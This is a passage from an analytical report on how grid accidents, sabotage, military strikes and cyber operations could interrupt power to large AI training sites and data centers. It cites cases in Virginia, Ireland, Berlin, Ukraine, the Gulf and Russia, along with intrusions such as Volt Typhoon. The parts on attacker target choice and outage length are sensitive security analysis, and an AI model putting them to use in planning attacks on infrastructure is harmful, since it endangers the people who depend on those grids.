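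Heathrow also took power from two other substations, and both were still working. But the airport's internal network was laid out so that each substation supplied a separate part of the airport, and engineers needed roughly half a day to reconnect the affected systems to the working supplies. Heathrow had backup generators for critical safety systems, but not for the whole airport.

The same thing could happen at a training site with several grid connections. A second connection shortens an outage only if it has enough spare capacity and the site's switchgear lets staff use it quickly. A training site would have some advantage over an airport, though, because it can restart hall by hall, while an airport has to restore and check its essential systems before it can fly any passengers.

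Heathrow reopened within a day, before anyone had replaced the burned transformer, because engineers rerouted power through the other two substations. Without those substations, the airport would have stayed closed until the grid company found another way to supply it.

### Accidental load losses in Virginia and Ireland

The best-documented accidents are sudden losses of load, in which many data centers disconnect from the grid at once. Two of the largest happened in northern Virginia, which has the world's biggest concentration of data centers. Dominion Energy is the utility there, and PJM Interconnection operates the regional grid, which stretches from Washington to Chicago. Ireland's grid operator, EirGrid, has recorded a series of smaller losses.

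| Accident | Cause | Load lost | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Virginia, July 10, 2024 | Failed surge protection on a transmission line | About 1,500 MW | About 1,260 MW stayed off the grid for hours |
| Ireland, June 6, 2026 | Fault at a Dublin substation | About 480 MW | Data centers typically stay below their earlier demand for an extended period |
| Northern Virginia, July 22, 2026 | A wire pulled out of its fitting on a transmission line | About 3,800 MW | Load back on the grid within 30 minutes |

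In the 2024 accident, automatic switches disconnected the faulty line and then repeatedly tried to reconnect it. Utilities normally do this because many faults, such as those caused by lightning, clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so every attempt caused a new voltage dip. NERC counted six dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. The data centers' own controls disconnected the 1,500 MW, not the utility's equipment. Most of the load stayed off the grid for hours because controls that count dips had moved it to backup power until staff switched it back. Mughees and colleagues add that the lost load was spread over 25 to 30 substations, so a fault on one line affected sites across a wide area.

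The July 2026 accident apparently began when badly tightened bolts let a fitting overheat until the wire came loose, according to Dominion's preliminary findings (Wharton 2026, *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*). PJM calls the resulting loss of load the largest of its kind in its history. The load dropped in two waves, of 2,970 MW and 1,099 MW. These add up to slightly more than the reported total of about 3,800 MW, perhaps because some of the load returned between them. A similar accident in February 2025 removed about 1,500 MW.

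EirGrid's *Fault Ride Through Issue Update and Assessment of Alternative Solutions* (2026) lists five losses of data center demand in Ireland since January 2022. The earliest was 74 MW, or 16 percent of data center demand at the time, and the one in June 2026 was 52 percent. EirGrid attributes the rise to the growth of data centers that cannot ride through faults. It kept the system secure each time. The slow recovery listed in the table is from Philip Lee's *CRU Seeks Further Representations on Data Centre Fault Ride Through Rules* (2026), a law firm's note on a consultation by Ireland's energy regulator.

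When the data centers in Virginia disconnected from the grid, they switched to backup power as designed, so their computers could keep working. The accidents are therefore better evidence that conventional backup works than that a grid fault stops AI. They are weaker evidence about training sites like Microsoft's in Atlanta, where the chips have no such backup.

These accidents are also a poor guide to sabotage. In both Virginia cases, the protective switches worked correctly and most of the surrounding grid stayed intact, so the operators faced the kind of single failure that N-1 planning covers. Repair crews could work safely, and nobody was trying to prolong the outage or cause another. The recovery times mostly reflect how quickly data center staff switched back to grid power, so they can't be used to estimate how long recovery would take after an attacker damaged equipment to cause a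 lasting outage.

### How a sudden loss of load affects everyone else

The same accidents show that large data centers can be a danger to the grid as well as dependent on it. A grid stores very little electricity, so generation has to match demand from one second to the next. When a gigawatt of demand disappears, the power plants keep feeding the same energy into their turbines. The surplus makes the generators spin faster, and the grid's frequency rises above its normal 60 hertz (Hz), or 50 Hz in Europe. At first it rises at this rate:

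rate of rise = normal frequency × lost load ÷ (2 × energy stored in the spinning machines)

On a 50 Hz grid whose spinning machines hold 30,000 megawatt-seconds of energy, a sudden loss of 900 MW of demand would push the frequency up by 0.75 Hz per second. With ten times as much spinning energy, the frequency would rise a tenth as fast. If it goes too high, generators disconnect to protect themselves, which can turn the surplus of power into a shortage.

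Northern Virginia belongs to the grid that covers most of eastern North America, which helped keep the frequency effects small, with peaks of 60.047 Hz in 2024 and 60.092 Hz in 2026. Ireland's grid can tolerate much smaller losses of load. EirGrid's rules limit the sudden loss of load to 900 MW across the island. Data center demand reached about 1,000 MW in June 2026, and EirGrid estimates that 90 percent of it could drop off after certain credible faults, which would bring the grid to that limit. To keep a margin, EirGrid has restricted electricity exports, since losing an export cable has the same effect as losing a large customer. It also runs more spinning machines that steady the frequency.

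Losing load also raises the voltage, because less power flows through the lines, and equipment that utilities use to support the voltage under heavy load can then push it too high. In July 2026, the first wave of data centers to leave the grid raised the voltage enough to make others leave too. This feedback is more worrying than the frequency readings, because each loss of load can cause the next. The grid's automatic equipment and its operators brought the voltage down before it went further, and PJM brought the imbalance between supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, well under the 30 that NERC's rules allow.

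McLaughlin (2026), in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*, reports that sensors recorded the disturbance from the East Coast to Chicago. Residents of northern Virginia described flickering lights and strange noises from their air conditioners and refrigerators. PJM said the disturbance did not affect the grid's reliability.

Mughees and colleagues cite 26 smaller events in Texas between January 2023 and September 2025. In each, the grid lost more than 100 MW of large electronic load after a voltage disturbance. These events involved cryptocurrency mining facilities, which use power electronics similar to those in AI data centers. Such load losses are therefore common, although gigawatt-scale cases are still few.

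A rival planning an attack would have to consider these side effects. Grid damage near a large cluster of data centers could disrupt power for millions of people while many of the computers kept running. The attack would then carry much of the escalation risk of a regional power cut but cause little of the intended delay.

### NERC's alerts and the coming standards

American regulators have treated sudden load loss as a reliability problem and have responded quickly by the electricity industry's standards. NERC sent utilities recommendations on large loads in September 2025. The utilities' replies showed that they generally lacked adequate procedures for handling the risks of data centers and similar loads.

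NERC followed up on May 4, 2026, with a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, titled *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). Its seven "essential actions" for utilities and grid operators include collecting accurate technical data from each site, studying how much load a single fault could remove, testing new sites before they open, and installing instruments that record what happens during a disturbance. The alert also calls for direct communication between grid operators and data centers. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) attributes the urgency to large loads dropping or oscillating within seconds, which left operators little or no time to react.

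Utilities had to report back by August 3, but NERC cannot punish them for failing to carry out the actions in the alert. Owens (2026), in *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds*, also stresses that the alert is not an enforceable standard. It puts no direct duty on the data centers, whose settings caused the Virginia losses.

On July 16, 2026, six days before the largest of those losses, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit enforceable standards by December 31. This first set will cover connection requirements and technical data but not a minimum for ride-through, which NERC expects to add in 2027. According to Wharton, the draft registration rules apply to sites of at least 50 MW that connect at 100,000 volts or more, so every gigawatt training site on the public grid should fall under them.

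PJM's Emanuel Bernabeu said after the July accident that the data centers were too sensitive to voltage and were disconnecting too early. Wind and solar plants once had the same problem, dropping off the grid during minor disturbances, and PJM and its members approved voluntary ride-through guidelines for them in 2019. Data center owners have reason to be cautious about a similar fix, since they chose sensitive settings to protect expensive equipment from bad power.

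Song and colleagues found ride-through requirements for large loads in Texas, Alberta, Denmark, the Netherlands and France, but not in Britain, Tokyo or PJM's territory. Ireland's regulator is still considering a rule that, according to Owens, would require a data center to restore 90 percent of its demand within half a second of the voltage recovering. EirGrid studied adding equipment to the grid instead and concluded that this would not be enough on its own.

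Such rules should make accidents like those in Virginia smaller and less frequent, and make a single fault less likely to disturb a whole region. They would not help a training site whose substation had burned down, because ride-through only works if the voltage comes back.

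## Recorded attacks on grids and data centers

Attackers can deliberately damage several things at once and attack again after repairs are finished, which makes attacks different from accidents. Saboteurs and armies have attacked power grids many times, and in 2026 Iran, Russia and Ukraine also attacked data centers. These attacks give some idea of how long grids and data centers stay out of service, and which of the two attackers choose when they can reach both.

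### Attacks on grids in peacetime

Small groups or individuals probably carried out the best-known attacks on Western grids.

| Attack | Attacker | Customers who lost power | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf substation, California, April 16, 2013 | Unknown | Hardly any | No lasting outage; equipment repairs took 27 days |
| Moore County, North Carolina, December 3, 2022 | Unknown; police had made no arrest two years later | About 45,000 | Four days |
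| Southeast Berlin, September 9, 2025 | Anonymous anarchists claimed it | About 50,000 | About 60 hours |
| Southwest Berlin, January 3, 2026 | The far-left Volcano Group claimed it | About 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses | Four and a half days |

The Metcalf attack showed that damaging grid equipment does not necessarily cut off power. The attackers damaged 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, at a cost of about $15 million, but demand was low that spring night and the utility routed power around the substation. The attack alarmed American regulators, who in 2014 ordered the owners of the most important substations to assess the risk of physical attack and protect against it.

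In Moore County and Berlin, the attackers disabled enough equipment at once to overcome the local network's redundancy. The utilities still restored everyone's power within five days, using repairs, replacements and temporary connections. If a training site without backup lost power for four and a half days, a 100-day training run would take about 5 percent longer.

A gigawatt site might have to wait longer for power than those households did, because a temporary connection that can supply a county may be useless to a site that size. An average American home uses about 1.2 kilowatts, so 45,000 of them need around 54 MW, roughly a twentieth of what the site needs.

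The Berlin attack of September 2025 is the most relevant to AI. A letter claiming responsibility named technology and defense companies in a nearby research park as the intended victims. If that was the real motive, the attackers targeted the grid to stop high-tech firms from working, and tens of thousands of neighbors also lost power. The group behind the January 2026 attack said it was targeting the fossil fuel industry.

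These cases also partly support Delaney's view that a state could damage grid connections without admitting it. Police never found out who attacked Metcalf, and a claim of responsibility posted online is weak evidence of who carried out an attack. But the attacks that stayed anonymous caused days of disruption at most. A state would probably have to do far more damage or attack repeatedly to keep a gigawatt site without power for months, and either would make its involvement harder to hide.

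### Russia's campaign against Ukraine's grid

Russia used cyberattacks against Ukrainian utilities for years before it began openly striking the country's electricity system with missiles and drones in October 2022.

In the first winter, the strikes mainly hit the high-voltage network. By early 2023, they had damaged or destroyed more than 40 percent of the most important transformers in government-held territory. A single wave on November 23, 2022, cut power to most of the country and disconnected all the nuclear plants under Ukrainian control from the grid. Operators reconnected the plants within about two days. By mid-February, Ukraine no longer needed scheduled power cuts, and in April it began exporting electricity again.

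Spare grid capacity helped Ukraine recover. Soviet planners had built the grid for heavy industry that has since shrunk, so it had more lines and transformers than wartime demand required. The national grid company also held spare equipment, and foreign governments and utilities sent more. Ukraine could also import power because its grid had been synchronized with continental Europe's since March 2022. Engineers put stone-filled cages and later concrete shelters around important equipment. These work well against flying fragments and many drones but less well against missiles, and the strongest shelters are slow and expensive to build.

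In spring 2024, Russia shifted its attacks to Ukraine's power plants and within a few months put about 9 GW of generating capacity out of action, equal to half of the country's peak demand the previous winter. Spare transformers could not replace the lost generation, and long rolling blackouts followed. The winter of 2025–26 was worse. A strike on January 9, 2026, left about 6,000 apartment buildings in Kyiv without heat. A week later, President Volodymyr Zelensky said the system could meet only 60 percent of the country's electricity needs, or roughly 11 GW out of 18 GW.

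A training site would have fared much worse than the grid as a whole. The grid still supplied electricity after more than three years of bombardment, and crews kept restoring what they could. But a one-gigawatt site would have needed about an eleventh of all the power available in January 2026, and operators who are rationing electricity supply hospitals, water pumps and heating first. The site could have had no power for months even while the grid operator was succeeding by its own standards.

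This also took thousands of missiles and drones in an open war. A rival that wanted to delay one AI project could hardly present an attack on that scale as a limited warning.

### The Iranian strikes on Amazon

Early on March 1, 2026, in the first days of the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Soon afterward, a drone came down near a third AWS data center, in Bahrain, and damaged it. *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers* describes the attacks as possibly the first to target data centers in a war.

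Banks, payment systems, ride-hailing and food delivery apps, and business software suffered outages. AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centers kept separate so that a failure in one should not spread to the others. Morocco World News reported that the strikes seriously impaired two of the three zones in the UAE. Amazon told customers to back up their data and move their work to the United States, Europe or the Asia-Pacific region.

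On September 15, more than six months after the strikes, Amazon reported that it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones or only in the Bahrain region (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). It was still replacing equipment and gave no date for the return of normal service. According to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026), the damage in Bahrain extended across several zones and exceeded what Amazon had designed its services to withstand.

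Most customers were working again long before the buildings recovered, because they had restored backups or copied their data to other regions.

### The Ukrainian strikes on Yandex

Russia began striking Ukrainian data centers in September 2026, claiming that Ukraine's armed forces used them. The strikes damaged at least six. One on September 23 cut off fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. Ukraine responded in October with drone strikes on Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine and many of its other online services.

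Drones hit three of Yandex's six data centers in Russia, according to *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026). They struck Sasovo on the night of October 7–8, Kaluga on October 9 and Vladimir over the following weekend. Yandex shut down Sasovo and Vladimir completely and lost part of Kaluga. The three sites have a combined capacity of about 115 MW.

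After Ukrainian drones damaged Yandex data centers, people in Russia could not order taxis, pay for things, open their email or use the company's voice assistant. Banks, shops and news sites that rented Yandex's servers also went down. Yandex's cloud business had about 64,000 customers, but the company has not said how many the strikes affected. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) found disruption in at least six countries.

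Yandex had prepared to lose one data center, but not several. Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* cites a BBC report that the company regularly practiced shutting down one of its six sites and moving the work to the other five. This is the data center version of N-1 planning, in which a grid is designed to withstand the loss of any one component. Both approaches fail when attacks disable more than one site or component. Yandex moved its workloads and kept most of its network running after the first strike, but its cloud platform went into emergency mode after the third.

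The recovery had several stages:

- Search, maps, taxis and email began to return within days, with some functions missing.
- By October 29, three weeks after the first strike, Yandex had restored the key functions of all its services, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, in *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026).
- By November 10, it had recovered 97.16 percent of its cloud customers' data. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reports that the remaining 2.84 percent, perhaps 100,000 terabytes, was gone for good. Customers who had used the company's backup tools lost nothing.
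- Replacement equipment could take up to six months to arrive. This estimate comes from an unnamed industry source quoted by the Russian newspaper Kommersant, and Yandex itself has given no date.

The sites at Sasovo and Vladimir also housed the three supercomputers that Yandex used to train AI models, so these strikes are the closest recorded case to an attack on AI training. Four specialists interviewed for an early report, Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026), were convinced that the strikes had seriously damaged the company's computing capacity. They thought soot had probably reached the electronics, because the buildings were cooled with outside air.

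Yandex later said that all three machines were unharmed. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) reports that the company had moved them to safer places and planned to resume training on them once they were running again. Yandex has an interest in reassuring investors and customers, but the specialists had not examined the machines, so its statement is the better evidence. If it is true, the strikes stopped AI training for weeks without destroying the AI chips.

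Yandex's supercomputers contain a few thousand chips and fit into other buildings, but a gigawatt site could not relocate in this way because few other places could house and power that much computing.

### Power equipment or server halls?

Both campaigns damaged power equipment, but the strikes hit the buildings themselves. Amazon listed structural damage, disrupted power delivery and water damage from firefighting. Fire crews also cut power to one of the UAE sites, including its generators, while they fought the fire. Part of the outage therefore resulted from a safety measure that would have followed any serious fire.

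Someone who read only the first public statements about the strikes might conclude that the grid had failed. Amazon at first said that "objects" had caused sparks and a fire, and named drones only a day later, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. After the Sasovo strike, Yandex reported a power outage and did not mention an attack, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*. A Russian farm inspection agency blamed its computer problems on a power outage in the Vladimir region.

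The lost data is stronger evidence of hardware damage, because an outage alone would not have erased the disks. Yandex blamed "critical damage to equipment" for its losses, and it lost whole modules at Kaluga. Something must have damaged storage hardware at Yandex's sites, and probably at Amazon's too, although fire, smoke and water may have caused more of the damage than the drones themselves.

The breakdown of the damage among transformers, batteries, cooling and servers is not public. The Insider reports that some Russian operators have since begun to protect the engineering equipment outside their buildings, which in a data center usually means power and cooling. They evidently regard this equipment as exposed, but the precaution does not prove that the October strikes hit it.

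Neither Amazon nor Yandex has attributed its losses to an attack on the public grid. From their accounts, the attackers appear to have targeted the data centers themselves and damaged the on-site power supply along with other parts of the facilities.

### Why the attackers chose data centers

Iran and Ukraine attacked the data centers themselves, although they had weapons that could reach the substations supplying them. Ukraine had already struck power plants and substations in Russia, so it had no general objection to such targets. Both countries' choices are evidence against the thesis that the grid is always the better target, but the strength of that evidence depends on their reasons.

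Connor Martin writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* that data centers are hard to defend because they are large, immobile and mostly above ground, and that they are expensive and slow to replace. Yandex had not designed its sites with drones in mind. Poor defenses explain why the strikes succeeded but do little to explain why Ukraine chose data centers, since substations also stand in the open and cannot move, and most have no better protection against drones.

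The attackers' statements suggest that they chose the data centers because of who owned them. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps said that it had struck Amazon because the company supported the US military. Iranian state media added that the Bahrain strike was meant to identify what role such data centers played in the enemy's military and intelligence work. The US military uses AWS for purposes that include running an AI model, but it has not said whether the strikes affected its operations. Zelensky described the attacks on Yandex as retaliation, saying, "We always respond in kind." *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) describes them as part of a broader Ukrainian campaign against infrastructure that Russia's largest businesses depend on.

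Governments choose such statements for their effect, and the target of the first Yandex strike is uncertain because the Sasovo data center is in a machine-tool plant with ties to Russia's defense industry, which may also have been a target. Still, the stated motives fit the pattern of the attacks. An attack on the Emirati grid would have punished the Emirates more than Amazon. A reply "in kind" to strikes on data centers has to hit data centers, and within days Ukraine hit another one, which Russia's largest bank, Sberbank, was still building.

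The attackers may also have made this choice because they wanted lasting damage, though neither Iran nor Ukraine said so, and a long repair does not prove it. Six months after the Iranian strikes, Amazon could not say when normal service would return, while the utilities in Berlin and Moore County restored power in less than a week. These cases are not directly comparable, because armies attacked Amazon and Yandex, while small groups attacked the grid in Berlin and Moore County. In Ukraine, where an army attacked both the transmission system and the power plants, the grid recovered from the worst single blow to transmission within days, but the loss of plants caused shortages that lasted into later winters. Damage to a data center may therefore last longer than damage to the lines that feed it, but not necessarily longer than damage to the plants.

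Backup power gives another reason to attack data centers directly instead of the grid, though the attackers did not mention it. As the accidents in Virginia showed, ordinary cloud data centers can keep working when the grid supply fails. An attack on a nearby substation would have cut power to the neighbors, while Amazon or Yandex ran on diesel for as long as fuel arrived. Russia's conduct in Ukraine fits this explanation. It had bombed the grid for almost four years, and Ukrainian data centers were still working when it started bombing them directly in September 2026.

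This reason is much weaker for training sites without backup power, like Microsoft's in Atlanta, and for any gigawatt site in an outage of several months. An attacker with good reason to ignore a cloud data center's substation might still attack a training site's.

None of the attacked data centers resembled a frontier training site. The three Yandex sites together have about a ninth of the capacity of the New Carlisle campus. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) puts them at about 11 percent of Russia's data center capacity, which would make the national total about 1,050 MW, roughly the capacity of New Carlisle. Martin notes an estimate that Russia is three to five years behind the United States and China in AI, and expects the strikes to have hardly any effect on the global AI race. Amazon's sites in the Gulf served ordinary cloud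 customers. The data centers in the six Arab Gulf monarchies have a total capacity of about 2 GW.

Iran and Ukraine were trying to hurt an enemy, its suppliers or its economy, not to keep a rival from finishing a particular model, which is the purpose that matters for MAIM. The attacks show that a government at war will strike a data center to hurt the company that owns it, but they are much weaker evidence about what a government would strike to delay a training run.

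The owners' responses may also affect later choices. Yandex is spreading its cloud computing over new regional sites and now turns on backups by default, according to ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026). Ukrainian officials are moving equipment underground and abroad. Iran's security chief said in October that data centers and undersea cables in the Gulf would be targets if the fighting resumed. Cloud services can adapt to such threats by spreading across sites, which is harder for a large training run.

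### Failed, secret and peacetime attacks

Most publicly recorded attacks succeeded, and failed ones usually appear only when they end in court. In 2021, a Texas man pleaded guilty to plotting to blow up an Amazon data center in Virginia, hoping to disable much of the internet. In 2023, the FBI arrested two people who had planned to black out Baltimore by attacking substations. Nobody knows how many other plots against grids or data centers failed or were never carried out, so no one can calculate a success rate from the recorded cases.

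Secret attacks are missing for a different reason. Transformers catch fire and cables fail without sabotage, and a company may not know what caused an outage or may not want to say. Amazon reported "objects" and Yandex a "power outage", and both incidents were identified as drone strikes within days because wars were going on and people were looking for drones. In peacetime, people might have accepted the same words without looking further. The record probably misses more attacks on the grid than on data centers, since a burning server hall draws more suspicion than a failed transformer. If states have secretly sabotaged one more than the other, it is more likely to be the grid.

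Iran, Russia and Ukraine also had less to fear from attacking because they were already at war. They could strike openly, claim the attack and expect retaliation no worse than what they already faced. The United States and China are not at war, so either would have to consider whether the other would find out who was responsible and how it would respond. No government is publicly known to have physically attacked a rival's AI data center, or its power supply, in peacetime.

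## Cyber operations against power grids

Governments break into the computer networks of each other's power companies in peacetime. These operations are easier to deny than a drone strike, and they rank below physical attacks on MAIM's escalation ladder. They might let a rival disrupt a training site's power supply without starting a war, but the outage would have to last long enough to delay training significantly.

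News reports often use "cyberattack" for events with very different consequences. Intruders with access to a utility's network can read its files, study its equipment and wait without customers noticing. They cause an outage when they stop a power plant or part of the grid from delivering electricity, and the outage ends when operators regain control and switch the equipment back on. If the attack does lasting damage, crews must repair or replace equipment before the power can return. Access alone does not delay a training run, but an outage usually delays it by hours or days, and lasting damage could delay it by months.

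| Operation | Result | Who lost power | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Ukraine, December 23, 2015 | Outage | About 230,000 customers | Up to six hours |
| Kyiv, December 17, 2016 | Outage | About a fifth of the city's demand | About an hour |
| Ukraine, October 10, 2022 | Outage | Not public | Not public |
| Poland, December 29, 2025 | Outage at one plant | No customers, as far as is known | Short |
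| Britain, July 2026 | Outage at one plant | No customers, as far as is known | Four days |
| Dragonfly, United States and Europe, 2015–2017 | Access | Nobody | None |
| Volt Typhoon, United States, since mid-2021 | Access | Nobody | None |

No publicly known cyberattack on a power grid has caused lasting damage in this sense.

### The blackouts in Ukraine

Western governments and security companies blame all three Ukrainian blackouts on Sandworm, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence. In 2015, the hackers cut power to about 230,000 customers, according to *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (2026). Crews drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand, which took up to six hours.

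The hackers who attacked Kyiv's grid in 2016 used Industroyer, malicious software written for grid equipment. They also tried to disable the tools that operators needed to restore power, but power returned after about an hour. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* gives 225,000 as the number of customers affected by this blackout too, but that figure is commonly reported for the 2015 attack. Ukraine's grid company put the loss at about 200 MW, or a fifth of what Kyiv was using that night.

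The security company Mandiant described the 2022 attack a year after it happened. The hackers caused an outage on the same day Russia launched its first mass missile strikes on Ukrainian cities and power facilities, so it is hard to tell how much of the disruption came from the hackers and how much from the missiles.

Russia had years of practice hacking Ukrainian utilities and, after February 2022, little reason to hold back, yet it relied on missiles and drones to keep the power off. This is fairly strong evidence that hacking was less effective for this purpose, at least against Ukraine, where foreign experts helped with cyber defense and crews knew how to run the grid by hand. A more automated utility with fewer field staff might take longer to recover from a cyberattack.

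### Power plants in Poland and Britain

On December 29, 2025, hackers attacked more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, describes two programs the hackers used to wipe data. The farms kept generating electricity, although the grid companies lost contact with them. The security company Dragos found that the hackers had damaged some control devices beyond repair, but power could flow before anyone replaced them.

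The hackers got further at a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), they stopped a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system. The operators reacted quickly, so the outage was short and the heating stayed on. CERT Polska calls this campaign the first purely destructive cyberattack on Poland's energy sector. It disclosed the attack on the smaller plant only in August 2026, after an investigation of more than three months.

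Investigators disagree about who was responsible. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska blamed a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies Dragos and ESET blamed Sandworm with moderate confidence. Both attributions point to Russia, so operating through a computer network did not conceal the suspected country for long.

The group that CERT Polska blames, also known as Dragonfly, got into the control systems of American and European energy companies between 2015 and 2017. It obtained the passwords it would have needed to disrupt them but caused no outage. If CERT Polska is right, the group later moved from gaining access to carrying out destructive attacks.

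In July 2026, a cyberattack reportedly shut down a British power plant for four days. TrendAI's *UK Power Facility Cyberattack Shutdown* notes that the wider power supply was unaffected and that many technical details are still unknown. The Washington Free Beacon opinion article *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy* attributes the shutdown to Iranian hackers and calls the plant relatively minor and the break-in fairly unsophisticated.

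The British case matters most for training sites that generate their own power. A site powered by a single plant, with no grid connection, would lose four days of computing, or about 4 percent of a 100-day training run.

### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state and named by Microsoft, is responsible for most of the Chinese presence in American networks that Krejsa warns about. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) dates the group's intrusions to mid-2021 and treats them as continuing. The group entered utilities and other organizations on the American mainland and on Guam, a US island in the Pacific with large military bases. In May 2023, Microsoft concluded with medium confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. US agencies later warned that Chinese state-backed hackers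 might be positioning themselves for disruptive attacks on American infrastructure, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*.

Accounts differ on whether Volt Typhoon is still inside critical infrastructure. In mid-2025, Kristina Walter of the National Security Agency said the group had been "not successful" at staying there, as reported in HSToday's *Volt Typhoon Was ‘Not Successful’ at Persisting in Critical Infrastructure, NSA Says*. But according to The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*, Dragos found in its next annual report that the group kept attacking American utilities through 2025, and warned that some breaches may never be discovered.

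Dragos has a financial interest in the threat because it sells protection to utilities, but it has also helped several infrastructure companies investigate these intrusions. Both accounts could be partly right if the government removed the intruders it knew about and others stayed hidden or came back. Officials can't know how many intruders they have missed, and Chinese-made components in the grid add to the uncertainty.

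The latest official account of Volt Typhoon is an advisory of April 23, 2026, from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and several foreign partners. It names the group among the Chinese groups that spy and steal data through networks of hijacked home and office devices, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026). In October, *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on research that traced a new network of this kind back over three years. Unnamed sources said the operation had also affected utilities and Energy Department facilities.

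American officials have accused another Chinese group, QTFY, of similar intrusions. In August 2026, the Justice Department seized three internet domains the group had used. Court records listed the Energy Department and power companies among its targets, according to *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026). The FBI said QTFY had targeted power companies, hospitals and others for nearly a decade, MeriTalk reports. The analyst Nikita Shah said in Semafor's *China intensifies hacking campaign* that the campaign's length and signs of data theft suggested "classic espionage."

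Hackers begin in much the same way whether they want to spy on a power company or black it out, so evidence of Chinese access is a better guide to what China could do than to what it intends. Hackers have gained access to many utilities but have not caused a major American blackout, and McDonnell (2026), in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*, writes that the country has so far avoided a large-scale breach of the grid. However, Alexander Fitzsimmons, then acting undersecretary of energy, said in March 2026 that expanding the grid for the AI race gives adversaries more to attack.

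Nothing in these accounts connects the intrusions with AI training sites. Bamber and Shelley say Volt Typhoon's apparent purpose is to disrupt vital services during a conflict over Taiwan. China could use the same access to cut power to a training site, but that would probably reveal the access, and American utilities would then search their networks for more intruders. A government that has spent years preparing for a war may not want to give up that access to delay one AI model.

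### The Pentagon's plans and China's reply

The United States appears to be making its own preparations. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that the Pentagon was in talks with leading AI companies about automated reconnaissance of China's power grids, utilities and sensitive networks. OODA Loop's *Pentagon moves to build AI tools for China cyber operations* summarizes the report, which relied on several people who knew of the plans. The AI tools would look for software flaws that American forces could use to break into and disable Chinese systems in a conflict. The Pentagon also wanted to use the tools on other adversaries' networks.

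Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied on March 2. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), Mao called the United States "the leading source of instability in cyberspace" and said it had been attacking China's critical infrastructure and "pre-positioning" in it since before the development of AI. American officials also use "pre-positioning" to describe Volt Typhoon's activity. Mao objected that Washington was making large technology companies serve military targets, and said China had raised its concerns through several channels and would protect its networks "with all measures necessary."

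There is more public evidence of Chinese operations against the American grid than of the reverse. Official advisories, court records and companies that investigated the break-ins describe Chinese access to American utilities. The evidence of American operations against China's grid consists of anonymous accounts of talks about future tools and an accusation from Mao, who gave no examples. Secrecy could explain much of the difference, since China publishes little about break-ins at its power companies. There is also a precedent, since the New York Times reported in 2019 that the United States had placed potentially damaging code in Russia's grid.

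Together, the accounts suggest that both countries are preparing to attack each other's power systems if they go to war. Each can cite the other's preparations to justify its own. One person familiar with the Pentagon's position described the AI plans as "a response to what's coming out of China."

### The GovAI scenario

A state with access to many utilities may still be unable to black out a country. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, by Matthew van der Merwe, examines what a very large attack would take. GovAI, a research organization that studies how to govern AI, published it in July 2026.

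Van der Merwe's scenario is an AI-assisted attack that causes $100 billion in economic damage. To cause that much damage, a blackout would have to affect around 100 million people for roughly a week, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Russia's 2017 NotPetya attack, which may be the costliest cyberattack in history, caused about $10 billion in damage, according to Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*.

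The scenario is four orders of magnitude, or about 10,000 times, more disruptive than any recorded cyberattack on a grid. A rough calculation gives a similar answer:

- **Scenario:** 100 million people × 168 hours = 16.8 billion person-hours without power
- **Ukraine, 2015:** 230,000 customers × 6 hours = 1.4 million customer-hours

The ratio is about 12,000. It falls to about 5,000 if each customer stands for two or three people.

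Van der Merwe considers two ways attackers could cause such a blackout. They could physically damage critical equipment, or they could set off a cascading blackout, in which one failure overloads the next part of the grid, and then prevent operators from restoring power. In both cases, the main limit seems to be the attackers' ability to organize people with many different skills against dozens to hundreds of targets, rather than any single technical step. Utilities run different equipment, so knowledge gained at one may not apply at another, and a mistake at any of them could expose the plan.

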